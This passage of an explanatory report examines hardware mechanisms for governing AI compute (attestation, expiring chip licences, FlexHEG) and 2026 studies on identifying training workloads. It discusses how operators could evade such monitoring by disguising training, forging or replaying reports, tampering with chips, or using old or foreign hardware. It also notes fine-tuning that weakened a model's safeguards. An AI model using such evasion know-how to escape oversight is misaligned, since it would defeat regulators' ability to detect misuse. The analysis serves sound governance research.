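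An operator who owns or runs the machine controls all of its software, and any measurement has to pass through that software before it reaches a regulator. The operator could switch off the reports, invent them or replay old ones from innocent work. The operator could also open the machine and interfere with the chip itself.

A self-hosting attacker is an operator, but is harder to monitor than the companies most of these proposals are designed for. A company that has agreed to inspections has a known address and something to lose if it cheats. The attacker hasn't agreed to inspections, and investigators may not know that the machine exists. Good results against tenants therefore mainly show what information a compute provider could add to its billing records.

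### Attestation, licences and FlexHEG

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Three of the main ideas are attestation, expiring licences, and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG).

| Mechanism | What it reports or blocks | What it must trust | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Reports that a genuine chip is running approved software | The manufacturer's keys and signed software | Near-term with existing commercial features; requires research to withstand a hostile state |
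| Expiring licence | Slows or stops a chip unless an authority renews its permission | The authority's key and a counter the owner can't reset | Requires research |
| FlexHEG | Reports on the chip's work and can enforce rules about it | A second processor and the sealed case around both | Requires research |

Nvidia's H100 already has the basic parts for attestation. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, has a valid signature. It can then produce a signed report for another computer to verify. In future, a developer might use the same technique to prove, without revealing the model, that a safety test took place.

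Nvidia built these features to protect cloud customers' data, not to restrain a chip's owner. Ansari cites a RAND report that found the features don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack. Attestation also has no effect on an owner who never requests a report from the chip, unless someone withholds something the owner needs, such as permission to keep using the chip, until a satisfactory report arrives.

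One design for expiring licences, by the researcher James Petrie, would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Each block would have a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. To refill it, the owner would need a new licence signed by an authority. The licence would have to match a random number generated by the block, so the owner couldn't reuse an old one. If the allowance reached zero, the block would stop its piece of circuitry and the chip would no longer work properly.

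Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be too few once designers add protection against physical attacks.

The RAND report describes a milder version, in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, an attempt on AISI's simulated company network that normally takes an eight-H200 server about six hours would take about 25 days.

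Licences don't require a constant internet connection. Gomes points out that hardware can check a licence locally and that someone can deliver a new one by hand. The authority doesn't have to know what the chip is doing, so a licence can be used to cut off an attacker but not to find one.

That could still be valuable. If investigators traced an attack to a server abroad and learned its chips' serial numbers from sales records, the authority could refuse to renew the chips' licences even if the local police refused to enter the building. For an attacker who hosts their own model, this would be the nearest equivalent to an account ban. The evidence would still have to come from victims or investigators, and the attacker could continue until the current licences ran out.

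*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes FlexHEG, the most ambitious of the three ideas. A second chip, called a guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it. It could read all the data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip, and some of the activity inside it. A sealed, tamper-proof enclosure would hold both processors and the AI chip's memory.

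The guarantee processor would sign its reports and encrypt them so that only the intended recipient could read them. Many devices could combine their results to show, for example, that a training run had stayed below a legal limit, without revealing the model. The processor could also enforce rules. Depending on the arrangement, the chip's owner or a group of governments could update those rules without replacing the chip.

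*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says the second processor would need to be fast enough to make its checks and, in some designs, to encrypt all of the AI chip's traffic. It would also need a reliable clock for rules that depend on time, a secure source of random numbers, and its own defences in case someone gets through the enclosure. If sensors detected an intrusion, the device would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the chip.

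Petrie and his co-authors are confident that some version of built-in monitoring is technically feasible. They expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a second processor.

A report from the Center for a New American Security estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. If the companies started now, the chips would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

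### Working out what a chip is doing

Three studies published in 2026 tested whether someone could identify a chip's workload without reading the customer's data. Each made a different assumption about which parts of the machine could be trusted.

In June, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier could use nine measurements that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, to identify whether a chip was training a model. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Of these runs, 867 trained a model, 352 ran inference, and 185 did other work, such as video processing or cryptocurrency mining.

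The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, and wrongly identified 3.1% of non-training work as training. If that false-alarm rate held in a data centre with 10,000 chips doing honest inference, the classifier would flag about 310 of them. A regulator could reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but would then miss more training.

Training is fairly easy to recognise because it uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same text. The computer uses the extra energy to work backwards through the model and calculate how to change each weight. An operator can spread the extra energy use over a longer period but can't get rid of it.

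Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training as other work, using 20 families of methods over five rounds, and improved the classifier after each round. Its average accuracy against families new to it was 95.2%, or 92.2% when including attackers who had studied its inner workings. Its worst result was against one of these attackers, when it detected 42.6% of the disguised training. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, which is more reassuring because training large models takes many chips.

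These results apply most directly to tenants. To use the method on an operator, a regulator would need a protected way to read the measurements, a signature showing that nobody had altered them in transit, and proof that nobody had replaced the classifier. The experiments covered only single machines with up to eight Nvidia chips. They didn't test serving many users at once, which is one of the most common kinds of inference in a real data centre.

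Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second, instead of using the chip's own measurements. A signal that a machine gives off as a by-product of its work is called a side channel. An operator's software can't forge this signal, though the operator can alter it by changing the work.

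The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work. Their detector correctly sorted 97% into training, inference and non-AI computing, even though its training data did not include the models being tested. They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested the detector on each disguise after leaving that disguise out of its training data. It detected at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth.

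An extra rule, which looks for a brief dip in power when the chip updates a model's weights, raised that last result to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so it may do less well against a new one. But the disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. The paper compares its results with an average of 98.2% in the June study. The correct figure for unfamiliar disguises is 92.2%, so the gap between the two methods is larger than the paper suggests.

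A power probe solves the problem of forged reports only where an inspector can install one. Somebody would also have to protect it from tampering and probably keep staff on site. This could work in a declared data centre whose owner had agreed to inspections, but an attacker would not agree to them.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, February 2026), the earliest of the studies, tested a method that doesn't require trusting the computer or the chip. A remote computer sends the chip tasks and times its answers. A busy chip takes longer because its other work competes for the same circuits. Two of the tasks were puzzles that the chip could solve only by trying many possibilities. One of these used large matrix multiplications, the main kind of calculation in language models. A third task was a long series of calculations that the chip had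 to do in order.

The fourth task tested memory. The researchers filled 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and asked questions about it at unpredictable times. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's ordinary memory instead. Running a model with 72 billion weights pushed some of the data out of the chip's memory, which the researchers could detect from the delay.

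These tests can show that a chip is busy or that its memory is full, but not whether it is training a model, running one or simulating the weather. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often the method would be wrong. The first three tests use power continuously and slow down legitimate work, while the memory test takes up most of an H100. All four need the owner to cooperate, at least by connecting the chip and answering the questions. A refusal would matter only if someone already knew about the chip and had the power to punish its owner.

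### Why detecting training doesn't detect an attack

A detector that perfectly distinguished training from inference would show only that an attacker's server was running inference, as millions of other chips do. Power and memory readings don't show whether a model is repairing a flaw or exploiting it.

More detailed measurements can reveal what a user wrote. GLM-5.2 is a mixture of experts, so it uses different groups of weights, or experts, for different tokens. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that reconstructed users' text from records of which experts a model used. A monitor that kept such records might recognise a malicious prompt, but it would do so by recovering much of the user's text.

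A FlexHEG processor might also have access to enough data to do this. Whoever set its rules could then read the private work of everyone who owned such a chip. Like a model provider, they would still have difficulty telling misuse from legitimate work, because a security tester and a criminal can send identical requests. They would also have less control than a provider, because the chip's owner would still run the software that prepares text for the chip and might be able to disguise that text.

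Ansari's September 2026 study of inference, *Beyond Training*, describes a less intrusive use of the same information. A company could log which experts a model used and work out the general type of task, such as programming or recalling facts. Ansari rates this as near-term, but none of the companies in the study offers it. The log would probably put Mozilla's engineers and the people attacking Firefox in the same category.

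The study rates 20 mechanisms against 12 kinds of adversary, defined by three levels of ability and four roles: a model's developer, the organisation running it, a user, and someone who retrains it. Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against a low-skilled user of somebody else's service. Against a state running its own models, Ansari rates 17 as inadequate and three as partly useful: attestation of the environment the model runs in, signatures on an agent's actions, and limits on the number of requests.

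Even those three would do little about a private attack server. The rating for request limits is based on the assumption that the state still has to go through a commercial platform to operate at scale, which a self-hosting attacker doesn't. Attestation and signatures help only if someone checks them, and an intruder can break into a victim's computer without presenting a certificate. The ratings are also largely one researcher's judgement. A second person independently checked how ready seven of the mechanisms were and agreed exactly on five.

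Ansari proposes governing the hardware to address open-weight models on private machines. But the April study found that most hardware mechanisms were meant to govern training, and that nobody had yet produced a comprehensive way to govern inference. Neither study therefore offers a developed method for detecting an attacker who runs a downloaded model.

Chips could limit the amount of inference regardless of its purpose. However, at its advertised speed, one H200 running GLM-5 could in theory take only two and a quarter hours to process the 100 million tokens AISI allowed for an attack attempt. A limit low enough to prevent a single attack attempt would make the chip almost useless to everyone else.

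### Governing hardware instead of access to models

Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* gives the most direct argument for trying anyway. In the 1990s, attempts to restrict exports of strong encryption failed because people could easily copy the software. Gomes argues that model weights are just as hard to contain, and that governments should control the physical chips instead.

He also argues that restricting open weights misses part of the problem. Researchers weakened the safeguards on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using as few as ten examples and less than $0.20. Closed models can therefore have the same weakness, although OpenAI could still improve its checks or withdraw the service.

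The stronger part of the argument concerns who loses from restrictions. Many countries can't train an advanced model but can adapt one that somebody else has published. Without open weights, they would have to send their data to foreign companies. Gomes would therefore let models circulate widely and put the safeguards in the hardware, starting with three rules:

1. Chips produce a signed record of every training run above a set size.
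2. The most capable models run only on approved hardware, which prevents unauthorised copies.
3. Chips report regularly that they are following the rules, and lose some of their abilities if they fail to do so.

The first rule wouldn't affect an attacker who only runs a model. The second could help protect a closed model, since stolen files would be useless without approved hardware. It wouldn't restrict the use of GLM-5.3, whose weights already work on ordinary chips. It is also hard to reconcile with open release, which lets anyone copy the weights.

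The technology for the second rule is also at an early stage. Gomes cites Keyfort, a system that moved protected programs between machines with a 0.7-second interruption. Those programs stored at most 16 KB of data, and a 4-bit copy of GLM-5.2 is about 29 million times larger.

Only the third rule would affect an attacker who hosts their own model. It would work much like an expiring licence, so a smuggled or stolen server might lose its abilities. But a criminal with a properly registered server and a plausible business could keep reporting on time while the model attacked a hospital.

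Gomes considers adoption a bigger obstacle than technical feasibility. He suggests offering manufacturers fewer export restrictions if they build in approved safeguards, so that they would gain customers by cooperating. This is a sensible incentive, but judging by Ansari's ratings, the engineering is also a large obstacle.

### Tampering, old chips and foreign chips

An owner with enough time and equipment may be able to defeat almost any protection inside a chip. Ansari divides such owners into three groups. Companies trying to avoid rules would mostly look for software flaws, which manufacturers can make much harder to exploit. Well-funded criminals could try selective physical attacks. Governments could use specialist laboratories, or tamper with chips before they leave the factory.

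Ansari argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect, because altering thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical even for a government, and inspectors could look for evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do. This is a good argument for a training cluster, but it is weak for a server with eight chips, where the attacker has to defeat the protection only eight times and no inspector is likely to visit.

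Most of the proposed protections would have to be built into new chips, so they would miss chips already in use, as controls on sales do. Gomes compares this with the gradual removal of leaded petrol, which did a lot of good even though old cars stayed on the road. But attackers would choose old, unmonitored chips on purpose, whereas drivers of old cars weren't trying to pollute.

Neither this monitoring nor American location checks would cover Chinese-made chips. Ordinary buyers might come to prefer those chips if American ones had an off-switch. Rahman and Tajdari tested only Nvidia hardware, so a monitor for Chinese or AMD chips would need new data.

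Ansari describes a closing window. Governments have the most influence while a few companies dominate the market, but the strongest mechanisms may not be ready until that influence has weakened.

### Surveillance, security holes and abuse

Monitoring built into every chip would mostly observe people who have done nothing wrong. Ansari writes that watching individual AI requests is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. Power and temperature readings are less intrusive but much less useful for detecting misuse. To recognise an attack in progress, a monitor would have to collect a great deal of information about everyone else's work.

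The monitoring equipment could become a target. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models, so an inspector's probe might leak the trade secrets of the company under inspection. If someone broke the encryption method built into a chip, its owner might have to replace the hardware. If chips needed licences that expire, a criminal who stopped the authority from sending renewals could shut down hospitals and cloud companies that had followed every rule.

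Governments could abuse the system too. Gomes accepts that they might use it to monitor legitimate research, hold back commercial rivals or deny computing power to political opponents. Even countries friendly to the United States might hesitate to run public services on chips that Washington could switch off.

To reduce these dangers, Gomes would require several governments or institutions to approve any shutdown, much as more than one person must authorise the use of a nuclear weapon. Every action would go into a log that nobody could secretly alter, and independent groups could inspect the log and challenge decisions. The rules would also expire unless governments renewed them.

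These safeguards would make abuse harder, but shared control could also protect an attacker. If a shutdown needed every government's consent, a state sheltering the attacker could refuse. A majority vote would remove that veto, but the same state would then have a strong reason to reject the chips and buy or build others.
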